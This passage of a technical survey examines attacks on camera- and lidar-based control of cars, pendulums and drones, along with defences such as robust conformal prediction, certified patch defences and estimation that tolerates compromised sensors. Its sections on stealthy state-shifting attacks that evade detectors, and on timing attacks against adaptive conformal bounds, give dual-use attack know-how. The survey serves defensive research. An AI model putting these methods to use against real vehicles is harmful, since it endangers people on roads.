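The controller corrects deviations caused by the attacker's mistakes just as it corrects those caused by a gust of wind. Suppose the mistakes add a deviation of up to m at every step, and the controller leaves a fraction ρ of the existing deviation after each step. The total then never exceeds m/(1 − ρ), which is 2m for ρ = 0.5 and 10m for ρ = 0.9. A controller that converges quickly therefore keeps the fake state close to normal behavior even when the attacker's estimates are poor. Designers could make the attack easier to detect by choosing a controller that converges more slowly, but the machine would then perform worse in normal operation.

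An attacker with no estimate can use the simpler rule s(t+1) = f(s(t)), which requires only the equations of motion. The two rules are identical for a linear machine, but for a nonlinear one the mismatch under the simpler rule grows with the shift, so larger shifts do more damage but are easier to detect.

The damage the attack can do depends on how the machine behaves without control, because the shift has to grow at the machine's own rate. If the attacker of the scalar machine made the shift grow by 30% per step instead of 20%, the fake state would receive an unexplained push of 0.1s(t) at each step. By the time the shift reached 1, that push would be as large as a typical disturbance and always in the same direction, and CUSUM detectors are good at finding such pushes. If a deviation in the uncontrolled machine grew by 50% per step, the shift would pass 1 in 12 steps without any such push.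 If deviations shrank by 10% per step, the shift would fade away.

Khazraei and colleagues also suggest that a less accurate perception network makes a system more resilient, because their upper limit on the attack's detectability rises with the network's ordinary error. This argument is much less convincing than the theorem, because a higher limit doesn't show that any detector would succeed. They also acknowledge that a less accurate network makes control worse when there is no attack.

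### The pendulum and the car

Khazraei and colleagues simulated two machines. The first is an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end by a motor at the base. A neural network trained on 500 pictures estimated the rod's angle, and a second sensor measured how fast it was changing. The controller, another neural network, turned camera pixels and the measured speed directly into a command. A χ² detector checked 100 times a second whether the estimated angle and the measured speed fit the equations of motion.

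The attack began by shifting both the angle and its rate of change by 0.001. With the rod length and friction in the simulation, a small shift doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so it reaches one radian (57°) in about two seconds. The attack drove the rod into the unsafe region whether the attacker's estimate of the true state was accurate or poor. The residuals were the same as without an attack when the estimate's error was at most 0.05, but visibly larger when the error was up to 0.5. The simpler rule, which needs no estimate, left the residuals at their normal level.

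In the other simulation, a car drove at 25 m/s (90 km/h), using a camera to keep to its lane and a separate sensor to measure its heading. The attacker moved the road image sideways by a few pixels and adjusted the heading reading to match. The car drifted left or right, depending on the sign of the initial shift. The team set the thresholds of a χ² detector and a CUSUM detector to give false alarms 5% of the time and ran 1,000 experiments. At each time step after the attack began, both detectors raised alarms as often as they had before it.

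The attack takes longer on the car than on the pendulum because the car's sideways deviation grows steadily rather than exponentially. The initial shift was 1 mm in position and 0.001 radians in heading. At 25 m/s, that heading shift moves the car 2.5 cm sideways per second. A centred car would therefore take about 29 seconds to use up the 0.735 m margin that Sato and colleagues give for a highway lane, compared with about 0.9 seconds under their road patch attack.

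The attacker could speed this up with a larger initial shift, but the attack would be much less certain to stay hidden. By the same calculation as for the scalar machine, the shift that Khazraei and colleagues used allows a detector to beat guessing by at most about 10 percentage points. A shift ten times as large would move the car out of its lane in about three seconds, but the limit would rise to about 80 points. The attacker of a pendulum faces a much smaller trade-off, because starting with a tenth of the shift delays the fall by less than a second.

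### What the attacker needs

The theorems are most informative about machines that diverge without control, such as a balancing robot or many drones. They give sufficient conditions for an attack, so a machine that doesn't meet them isn't necessarily secure. Khazraei and colleagues say one can prove some protection for machines that are stable without control, but they don't give the proof. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) studies the related case of false data that grow as a power of time, and looks for conditions under which they can stay hidden.

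Road vehicles fall somewhere in between. A shift in the braking car's distance reading neither grows nor fades by itself, but an 8 m shift present from the first reading can cause a crash without growing.

The attacker also has to know the equations of motion and how the sensors' measurements depend on the state. This assumption is realistic for a mass-produced car, which anyone can buy and test. The attacker doesn't need to know the perception network or the noise statistics. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes an even better-informed attacker, who also knows the controller and the detector's threshold and keeps every deviation within the detector's tolerance. The paper's proposed defence relies on a set of sensors that the attacker can't reach.

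Controlling the sensor data is the hardest requirement, because the attacker has to falsify every sensor that would reveal the shift. In the scalar machine, a second, uncompromised sensor would differ from the first by s(t), and comparing the two would expose the attack once the shift exceeded the noise. With a camera, the attacker has to supply, at every step, a new image that matches the fake state. Khazraei and colleagues prove that suitable images exist, but not that anyone can compute them for a real road. In the car simulation, moving the image sideways was enough, because the controller mainly needed the position of the lane lines. On a busy road, the attacker would have to move nearby cars farther across the image than distant ones.

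They don't expect physical methods such as lidar spoofing to achieve this, and assume the attacker alters the images digitally. The attacker might change the camera's firmware or the software that reads it, or intercept the data on the way to the controller. They note that people have already installed custom firmware on production cars from Hyundai and Tesla. By contrast, in the usual threat model for sensor spoofing, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the attacker has no access to the vehicle's settings or software and can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors from outside. Of the attacks on cars described earlier, Zhou and colleagues' attack on cruise control is the closest to digital alteration of this kind, because it altered pixels after the camera had recorded them.

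The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that reliably catches printed patches and lasers. But a physical attacker only has to get past the detector in the car, and the 4 alarms in 400 scenes suggest that this can be easy. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* recommends hardware attestation, in which the hardware verifies that nobody has altered a sensor's output before the detector uses it. This would limit attackers to physical methods by blocking the digital route that Khazraei and colleagues have in mind. Neither attestation nor the tamper-revealing sensors that Dalrymple and colleagues favour would stop a printed patch.

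## Statistical and certified bounds built to withstand attack

If a monitor can miss an attack, the error bound has to hold during the attack. *Certified robustness* is a proof that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input change in a defined set. The set formalizes a threat model, such as "the attacker changes each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range" or "the attacker covers one square of at most 2% of the image". The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network, as long as the changes stay inside the set.

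### Calibrating on the worst case

To get an ordinary conformal bound, the designers of the braking car record the largest distance error in each of 999 approaches and take the 990th smallest. In *robust conformal prediction*, they instead compute and rank the largest error that any permitted image change could have caused in each approach. If the largest error in an approach was 1.2 m but a permitted change could have raised it to 2.1 m, they use 2.1 m in the ranking.

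Coverage survives because the new approach, without an attack, is exchangeable with the recorded ones. Its worst-case error depends only on its clean images, and the same rule produced the recorded worst-case errors, so these errors are exchangeable too, and the attacker's choice can't affect their ranking. The new worst-case error therefore exceeds the bound, the 990th smallest recorded one, with a probability of at most 1%. The error that the attacker causes can't be larger than the worst case, so it also exceeds the bound at most 1% of the time.

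The designers can use an overestimate instead of the exact worst case. This makes the bound larger than necessary but keeps the guarantee, which an underestimate can break.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) proves the guarantee for this version, called VRCP-C, and for VRCP-I, which does the extra work at run time. VRCP-I calibrates as usual. For each new image, it computes the range of outputs over all images within the permitted distance of the one received. The clean image is among them, so the range includes the clean image's output. This allows a different attack size for each image, but the computation has to keep up with the camera. VRCP-C does all the extra work in advance and suits a safety proof better, because reachability analysis needs a fixed number b.

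An attacker might also tamper with the calibration data. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) assume that at most k records are false and search for the most cautious threshold consistent with that assumption. If someone may have falsified any five of the 999 distance errors, the designers can use the 995th smallest instead of the 990th. Even if all five false records understate large errors, at least 990 of the true errors are no larger than that value.

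### How to compute the worst case

Nobody can run a network on every image in the set, so the designers need a mathematical bound on how much its output can change.

*Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting scores. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy images, so the average can only change slowly. Let s̃ be the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, σ the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and ε the largest permitted change. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

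worst-case score ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s̃) + ε/σ).

When ε is half of σ, a score of 0.10 can rise to at most 0.22. This bound holds for any network, even one whose internals the designers don't know.

However, the formula requires the true average, which the designers can only estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues did not correct for this when they introduced smoothing into conformal prediction in 2021, so their formal guarantee was invalid. A later correction restored the guarantee but made the results much more conservative. Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2024 method gets a tighter bound by using the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of only the average.

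*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) avoids the repeated sampling. It adds noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then compensates by calibrating for a higher coverage. With Gaussian noise, a calibrated coverage of β guarantees

coverage under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − ε/σ).

To keep 99% when ε equals σ, the designers have to calibrate for about 99.96%, which takes at least about 2,300 calibration cases. The guarantee averages over the random noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed. A car would therefore have to draw fresh, unpredictable noise, much as some lidars randomise their pulses.

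*Neural network verification* instead follows the permitted range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the next layer takes that range as an input. The true range may be narrower, because a and b may depend on the same pixels and so be unable to reach their extremes together. Exact methods account for this but take too long on large networks, while fast methods let the overestimate grow from layer to layer. Jeary and colleagues use fast methods, which also handle limits on the change to each pixel value. On their hardware, computing the bounds took about 0.5 seconds per image for a small network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one, both too slow to use at run time in a car that takes ten images a second.

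*Lipschitz-bounded networks* make the calculation almost free. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves by more than L times the change in its input. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, train networks whose construction keeps this constant at 1. If the function that turns the network's output into a score has constant Lₛ, then

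worst-case score ≤ ordinary score + Lₛ ε.

With Lₛ = 2.5 and ε = 0.02, no permitted change raises the score by more than 0.05. The same allowance applies to every image, so the calibration and run-time versions give identical results. But the designers have to train the network this way from the start. The method covers only limits on Euclidean length. Massena and colleagues state that most deep networks have a finite constant, but they exclude networks based on attention, which is common in recent vision systems.

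### What attacks do to ordinary sets, and what robustness costs

Most experiments concern image classification, where conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one. A set of all labels has perfect coverage but is useless, so an attack can do damage either by lowering coverage or by making the sets too large to use.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal prediction sets in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, using CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 labels. On clean images, the sets contained an average of 1.03 labels for CIFAR10 and 2.39 for CIFAR100. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, coverage stayed high but the sets grew to include nearly all the labels.

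*Adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked images, reduced the average set sizes under attack to 2.54 and 14.29 labels. But higher accuracy did not guarantee smaller sets. On CIFAR100, MART, a more elaborate training method, raised accuracy under attack from 24.9% to 27.4% but also increased the average set size to 15.26 labels.

Jeary and colleagues compared the robust methods against attacks with a Euclidean length of at most 0.03 on CIFAR10 and 0.02 on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels. The target coverage was 90%, and each entry below gives the measured coverage and average set size.

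| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Corrected smoothing | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Corrected smoothing, with scores rescaled | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |

Under attack, ordinary conformal prediction lost only one or two percentage points of coverage. To prevent that loss, VRCP needed prediction sets about two to three and a half times as large, and corrected smoothing without rescaling returned every label. The larger sets may still be justified, because the robust guarantee covers every attack of the stated size, while the 87.8% coverage is the result of one attack algorithm. The robust methods' high coverage shows how much of the increase in set size comes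 from overestimating the worst case.

The attacks were also very small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of one brightness step out of 255 to every value in a CIFAR10 image has a Euclidean length of 0.22, about seven times the limit on the attacks.

Tests with a numerical output are closer to the braking car's problem. Jeary and colleagues tested networks that predicted a range for the players' total reward in three simulated games from their starting positions. In one game, an attack that could change each input by up to 0.04 lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from its 90% target to 74.5%. VRCP-C achieved 96.6% with intervals 64% longer. If the braking car's bound grew in the same proportion, from 2 m to 3.3 m, its trigger would move to 36.6 m and it would sometimes stop 6.6 m short. Drivers could tolerate that, but the inputs in these tests were lists of coordinates,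 not camera images.

Massena and colleagues extended the comparison to ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. At an attack size of 0.02, their sets contained 111 labels on average and had 97.4% coverage, while the 2024 smoothing method's sets contained all 1,000. Their method took 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 7.9 for smoothing. They could test the smoothing method on only 500 images, but their own sets still averaged 118.5 labels on a sample of that size. Speed is no longer a problem for this approach, but a set of 111 labels is of little use for driving.

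Designers who don't want larger sets can keep the ordinary bound and calculate how far its coverage could fall under attack. For the braking car, they would count how many of a fresh group of recorded approaches have a worst-case error within 2 m at a given attack size. Massena and colleagues add a correction for chance that makes the result valid for all attack sizes at once, with a chosen confidence. The data must be fresh because reusing the calibration runs would make the result look too good, an error they found in two earlier papers. A safety team can use the result to see how large an attack the existing bound can withstand.

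### Calibrating with attacked data

A simpler idea is to attack the calibration images and use the resulting errors. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied this on four image collections with two types of network. Coverage rose with stronger attacks on the calibration images and fell with stronger attacks on the test images. If both attacks have the same strength and use the same algorithm, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the ordinary guarantee applies.

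A defender rarely knows an attack's strength in advance, and Qian and Xing acknowledge that exact coverage is impossible without that knowledge. They aim instead to keep coverage within a band, such as 88% to 92% for a 90% target. Their theory predicts that using a stronger attack during calibration shifts the range of test attack strengths for which coverage stays in the band, without widening it. In their experiments the range did widen, possibly because the theory is an approximation for very small attacks.

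Calibrating an error bound against an attack can be useful in engineering, but it doesn't give a bound for a proof, because an attack algorithm finds a large error, not necessarily the largest one. If the calibration attack raises the distance error to 2.4 m and a better one could raise it to 3.1 m, the bound underestimates the worst case. Qian and Xing used a quick attack with a single optimisation step for both calibration and testing, so their results don't show what happens when the attacker's algorithm is better than the defender's.

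### A guarantee for any sequence of data

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs neither exchangeability nor a defined set of changes. It adjusts the bound after every observation. Let α be the desired miss rate and α(t) the rate for which the method sets its bound at step t. After each step it computes

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers α(t), which makes the next bound larger, and a success raises it slightly. When α(t) reaches zero, the bound becomes infinite and a miss is impossible.

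The miss rate over T steps then differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT),

whatever the data. An attacker could choose every value and the inequality would still hold. With α and α(1) at 1%, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 frames, the difference is at most 2 percentage points, and it shrinks as T grows.

But the guarantee covers only the average miss rate, and a 1% rate over 10,000 frames allows 100 misses in a row. At ten frames a second, that is ten seconds without a valid bound, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 200 m. The road patch moved a car out of its lane in less than one second.

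The update rule allows an attack to cause a long run of misses without pushing the overall miss rate above its target. Suppose the car drives for 16.5 minutes on an easy road without a miss. Over those 9,900 frames, α(t) rises from 1% to 50.5%, so the bound shrinks to roughly the median of the reference errors. An attack then causes 100 large errors in a row, which bring α(t) back to 1%. The overall miss rate is exactly 1%, so the method's guarantee still holds. An attacker can therefore benefit by waiting for a long easy stretch to shrink the bound.

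A larger γ shortens the runs of misses. With γ = 0.25, at most five misses can occur in a row. However, at that setting, one ordinary miss when α(t) is 1% makes the bound infinite for about 95 frames, so the car would have to stop or hand over control for nearly ten seconds.

The method also requires feedback after each frame on whether the bound held. This is easy to get in forecasting, where the true value arrives later, but a car under attack has no trustworthy distance measurement for computing err(t). If it uses the attacked sensor for this check, the guarantee applies to error measured against the false readings.

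### Masking a patch twice

A patch changes few pixels, but it can change them completely, so guarantees that assume small changes don't cover it. Certified patch defences instead cover any change confined to one region of limited size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects any image classifier by covering parts of the image with blank squares, called masks.

The designers first choose a family of masks such that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, which is about 2% of the area, 36 overlapping masks of 64 × 64 are enough. The algorithm then works as follows:

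1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it notes the majority label and every mask that gave a different one.
3. For each of these dissenting masks, it adds every mask in the family as a second mask and classifies the results. If all of them still give the dissenting label, it outputs that label.
4. If no dissenting label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

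If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. The mask that covers the patch produces the correct label because the patch is no longer visible, so if all the labels in step 1 agree, they are correct. A wrong dissenting label can't pass step 3 and overrule a correct majority, since one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority is wrong, the mask that covers the patch gives a dissenting label, which passes step 3 because it stays correct under every second mask.

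The designers can check this condition for a known test image by classifying the image under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that pass. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) trained the classifier on images covered by the masks that most degraded its predictions. This raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%. There are fewer types of road sign than ImageNet labels, so a sign classifier might do better.

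The assumed patch is small compared with those used in the attacks on signs. If a stop sign 75 cm wide fills the image, a square patch covering 2% of the area is about 11 cm on each side. Two stickers placed far apart violate the assumption of a single patch, and a full poster alters the whole sign.

If the network instead reads the whole camera image, the patch fills more of the image as the car approaches. A patch that covers 2% of the image at 20 m covers 8% at 10 m and 32% at 5 m, so the certificate is valid only beyond a certain distance. That may be enough for a car that remembers signs, provided the certificate guarantees at least one detection before the car has to brake. Certified accuracy doesn't show whether this condition is met, because it scores each image separately.

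### From a certified image to a closed-loop proof

A closed-loop proof needs a limit on the error in the quantities that the controller uses, at every state the machine could reach. Wang and colleagues, who derive an error bound η from a limit on image changes, show how η enters the next step. For a machine with linear equations and the control rule u = Kx̂, the reachable sets follow

X(k+1) = (A + BK) X(k) ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ W.

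A and B describe the physics, W is the set of possible disturbances, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The one-number machine from the discussion of stealthy attacks has A = 1.2, B = 1 and K = −0.7. Without disturbances, if the state is within w of zero, it will be within 0.5w + 0.7η of zero at the next step. If η = 0.2, a machine that starts within 0.28 of zero therefore stays there, whatever permitted errors the attacker chooses. The slowly growing shift that defeats every detector doesn't matter, because the certificate limits how large it can become.

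The hard part is justifying η for images that the machine has not yet captured. Wang and colleagues distinguish a run-time check, which covers images near the current one for a short period, from a design-time check, which covers all the images the machine might encounter. The design-time check is much harder, and existing methods can do it only for small, simple networks.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, make the problem manageable by describing images with a few physical quantities. A slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so a limit on pixel changes would have to be enormous to include it, but a single angle describes the turn exactly. Their method handles each step of the control loop in the following order:

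1. It starts with a range of states, such as an arm angle between 40° and 45°.
2. For each moving object in the scene, it computes a lower and an upper limit on every pixel as linear functions of the object's rotation and position.
3. It layers the objects over the background, taking account of which hides which, to get limits on every pixel of the whole image.
4. It passes these limits through the neural network controller, which gives a range of commands.
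5. It passes the commands and the states through the equations of motion, which gives the next range of states.

Repeating the procedure produces reachable sets that enclose every true trajectory of the modelled system.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on three standard simulations: a pole balanced on a cart, a swinging pendulum and a pair of linked arms. The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. The sets remained useful for several time steps but grew looser, especially for the outer of the two linked arms. At the highest resolution, computing the pixel limits for one step took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum and 26.2 seconds for the linked arms. Designers can run this calculation offline, so the loosening of the sets is a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

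In these tests, the range of images came from uncertainty about the machine's state, and nobody had tampered with the camera. To cover an attacker who tilts the camera by up to 2°, the designers would have to add the tilt as another quantity with its own range. The method also requires equations of motion and a scene that can be divided cleanly into known objects. A road with pedestrians, shadows and unfamiliar vehicles is much harder to divide up than a cart with a pole. Estornell and colleagues say that a real machine would need a further guarantee connecting the simulation to reality.

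Robust conformal prediction could supply the bound for a real camera, since it uses recorded images instead of a simulated scene. But an attack that pushes a car towards the edge of its lane also changes the images the camera captures next. The recorded runs don't contain those views, so their worst-case error doesn't apply to the attacked run. Designers would need images from every state the attacked car could reach, or a model that generates them reliably.

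### Attacks outside the defined sets

Small pixel changes, one patch of limited size and a limited camera shift are three separate threat models, and a certificate for one does not cover the others. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes an image by a Euclidean length of 1.7, more than 50 times the largest size in Jeary and colleagues' image tests. In preliminary trials by Qian and Xing, a smoothing method designed for limits on Euclidean length lost its coverage on CIFAR100 when the attacker could instead change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Changing every value in such an image by that amount also gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

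Many attacks that work on cars are outside all three sets. The road patch was tens of metres long, and its image grew as the car approached. A projector can add light across the whole scene, and a worn-looking traffic cone changes both the camera image and the lidar points.

The designers could enlarge the set of changes that the certificate covers, but the network's output must then stay correct under every change in the larger set, which is impossible once the set is large enough. Lidar removal attacks require a set that large. They can move almost any point in the attacked sector to any distance along its beam, so the set has to include nearly every possible arrangement of points there. The same point cloud could then come from an empty road or from a road with a pedestrian on it, and no network that receives only those points can be certified to tell the two apart.

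## Safety proofs that tolerate compromised sensors

A car whose lidar is under attack may have other sensors that the attacker hasn't reached. Designers can build a safety proof on this possibility by using a threat model that limits the number of sensors the attacker controls (usually called s) but allows any error in those sensors. They don't need to know which sensors are affected.

### Three distance sensors

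Suppose the braking car has three separate distance sensors, each accurate to within 2 m when nobody interferes with it, and uses the median of their readings. Say the true distance is 33.3 m and the two intact sensors report 32.0 m and 34.9 m.

| Attacked sensor's report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 24.0 m | 32.0 m |
| 33 m | 33.3 m | 33.0 m |
| 100 m | 55.6 m | 34.9 m |
| no object (infinite distance) | infinite | 34.9 m |

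The attacker can push the average anywhere, but the median always lies between the two intact reports or equals one of them, so it stays within 2 m of the true distance. The original proof therefore holds again with the same 35.3 m trigger. It also covers a hiding attack on one sensor, which no finite bound on that sensor's own error could cover.

If two sensors are attacked and both report 8 m too much, the median is also 8 m too high, and the car hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s, as it did with a single sensor.

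Using the median also weakens the statistical guarantee. Suppose each sensor's error stays within its 2 m bound in 99% of runs. An attacker who knows that one sensor is already wrong in a particular run can falsify another, so that two of the three reports are wrong. The designers therefore have to count as a failure every run in which any of the three sensors would exceed its bound by accident. That can be up to 3% of runs, so the guarantee falls from 99% to 97%.

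### Why the limit is 2s

Most machines carry sensors that measure different things, so they can't take a median of the readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many attacked sensors a machine described by linear equations can tolerate. They assume an attacker can add any value to the readings of up to s sensors. The attacked sensors are unknown but stay the same over time, and the remaining sensors have no noise.

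They proved that the true state can be recovered from T rounds of readings exactly when

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2s for every z ≠ 0.

Here A describes the physics, C turns a state into sensor readings, and supp lists the sensors whose reading isn't zero. The vector z is the difference between two possible states. The condition requires any two different states to produce different readings on more than 2s sensors. Equivalently, the readings must still determine the state after the loss of any 2s sensors.

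Tolerating s attacked sensors requires 2s spare sensors. Suppose two states, a and b, produce different readings on only 2s sensors. If the true state is a, the attacker can falsify half of those sensors to match b, and if the true state is b, the attacker can falsify the other half to match a. The complete record is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the states apart. Conversely, if one record were consistent with two states, with at most s false sensors in each case, the true readings for those states would differ on at most 2s sensors, which is impossible with 2s spare sensors.

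A machine can therefore tolerate an attack only if the attacker controls fewer than half of its sensors. With two sensors it can tolerate no compromised sensor, with three at most one, and with five at most two. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that almost all linear machines reach this maximum, meaning that a machine with randomly chosen numbers in A and C would reach it.

Real sensors aren't random, though, so they may tolerate fewer attacks than the general maximum. For example, a car might have three distance sensors and three speed sensors. Successive readings from one distance sensor reveal both distance and speed, but speed sensors alone never reveal distance. The general maximum for six sensors is two attacks. To tolerate two, the car would have to be able to determine its distance after losing any four sensors. It can't do that if it loses all three distance sensors, so it tolerates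 only one attack.

Recovering the state can also take a lot of computation. The most reliable method searches exhaustively for the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the record. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster calculation that minimises the total size of the mismatches instead of their number. For three sensors that measure the same distance once, it gives the median. On other machines, it may correct fewer attacks than the exhaustive search.

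A closed-loop proof needs an error bound that holds with noise. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) provides one for a class of nonlinear systems whose measurements arrive at irregular times. If more than half of the outputs are free from attack, the estimation error has a bound that doesn't depend on what the attacker does. The paper applies this to monitoring power distribution networks.

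### Staying safe without knowing the state

Staying safe can require less information than fully reconstructing the state. Suppose the braking car has only two distance sensors and one of them may be under attack. The car can't determine which reading is correct, but it can brake as soon as the smaller one falls to 35.3 m. The intact sensor overestimates the distance by at most 2 m, so the car always brakes in time. However, an attacker can stop the car at any time by making one sensor report a short distance.

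Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, developed this idea for linear machines. They assume an attacker who knows everything, including the defence, and can falsify s fixed sensors without limit. Their analysis distinguishes three cases:

| The state can be determined after removing | States that can explain the readings |
|---|---|
| any 2s sensors | only the true one |
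| any s sensors, but not any 2s | a finite number |
| not always after removing s sensors | possibly infinitely many |

In the middle case, the controller treats every state that could explain the readings as possibly true. It looks for a command u that satisfies a control barrier condition for all of them:

h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x).

Here h is the barrier function, B describes the effect of the command, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The condition lets h fall by at most a fraction γ of its value in each step. The controller selects the command closest to the originally planned one from those that satisfy the condition.

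Such a command may not exist. If one sensor reports that a car is about to cross the left edge of its lane and another reports the same for the right edge, no steering command is safe in both cases. The braking car avoids this because braking is safe at every plausible distance. Tan and colleagues therefore also give a condition that designers can check in advance. Roughly, if an attacker could conceal a difference between states, that difference must have no effect on h, now or later.

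Finding all the plausible states by brute force means trying every possible set of attacked sensors. There are 462 such sets when five of 11 sensors are under attack, and 352,716 when ten of 21 are. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) avoid this search in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* by splitting the machine's motion into parts that evolve separately. For each part, they collect the values that enough sensors agree on, then choose a command that is safe for the worst combination.

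One simulation used an unstable machine with 11 sensors, five of them under attack. Each part of the motion was visible to at least nine sensors. In the worst case, five compromised sensors report the same false value and only four intact ones report the true value, so a majority vote would pick the false one. The new method keeps every value that at least four sensors support, so it never discards the true one. Without protection, the machine left the safe region. With the fast method, it stayed inside, though it kept farther from the edge than necessary and changed the planned commands more than an exact search did.

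That simulation had no measurement noise, which Tan and colleagues left for future work. This is a serious gap for perception systems, because their method counts sensors as agreeing only when the readings match exactly, and two neural networks will almost never output the same distance.

*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) covers robots subject to noise and uses a neural network as the barrier function. It assumes that the attack follows one of a finite list of patterns, each affecting a particular group of sensors. Each pattern has a set of safe commands, and a command that belongs to every set is safe whichever pattern is real. If the attack biases the estimates so much that the sets have no command in common, the controller has to rule out some of the patterns before it can choose a command.

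### A proof for a drone with lidar

These methods treat each sensor as either intact or entirely false. A lidar produces thousands of points, and an attacker may be able to falsify only some of them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults*, use the remaining points to decide which of the other sensors to trust. Their controller works as follows:

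1. It runs several state estimators in parallel, each using a different group of position sensors that is large enough to determine the state.
2. It looks for one command that is close to what every estimate calls for. If there is one, it uses it.
3. If there isn't, it takes each estimated position and computes from a stored map the scan that the lidar would record there. It then compares this with the real scan.
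4. If the two differ by more than noise can explain, it removes one sector at a time from both scans until the rest match.
5. It discards the estimates that still disagree with the lidar and looks again for a command that suits the remaining ones. If there is still none, it also discards the estimates that fit their own sensors' readings worst.

The safety proof uses a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state that is never negative. Its value is at most γ at every permitted starting state and at least 1 at every unsafe state. On average it may rise by at most c in each step, even if the command differs from the ideal one by a set amount. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the barrier condition above.) A function with these properties is unlikely to climb from γ to 1 quickly, and so

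P[the machine stays safe for T steps] ≥ 1 − γ − cT.

With γ = 0.01, c = 0.00001 and ten steps a second, the guarantee is 98% for the first 100 seconds. It then weakens steadily and reaches zero after 2.75 hours.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues simulated a city delivery drone that had one lidar and two inertial navigation units, which estimate position from measured motion. The attacker shifted one unit's position estimate by 20 m. In a second scenario, the attacker also added a false obstacle to the lidar scan, 10 to 15 m from the drone. The new controller identified the compromised unit in both scenarios and removed the false obstacle in the second. The drone avoided all the real obstacles, while a drone with a standard controller entered the unsafe area. But the standard controller relied entirely on the compromised unit, so although the comparison shows that the attack was dangerous, it does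 not show that the new method beats other defences. The case study gives no values for γ and c.

In the second scenario, the attacker interferes with two of the three sensors, although the 2s condition allows only one. The proof can cover this case because it assumes the lidar attack affects only a narrow sector. The rest of the scan then works as an intact third sensor, so it can be used to tell which inertial unit is right. The proof therefore depends on how much of the scan the attacker can reach.

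### The lidar proof's assumptions

The proof assumes that false points fill at most 8° of the scan, that the map is accurate, and that the uncompromised sensors are enough to determine the state. Later evidence has weakened all three assumptions.

The 8° limit came from a 2019 experiment. Later equipment reached more than 80° on the same lidar model, so a proof can't rely on the earlier limit. In their 2025 survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues still list narrow injection angles as a practical obstacle.

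The method might also work against a wider attack. The proof uses the lidar only to check the drone's position, and in a street lined with buildings, a scan with 90° missing may still match only one place on the map. Designers could therefore assume a much wider attacked sector if they showed that the rest of the scan always determines the position.

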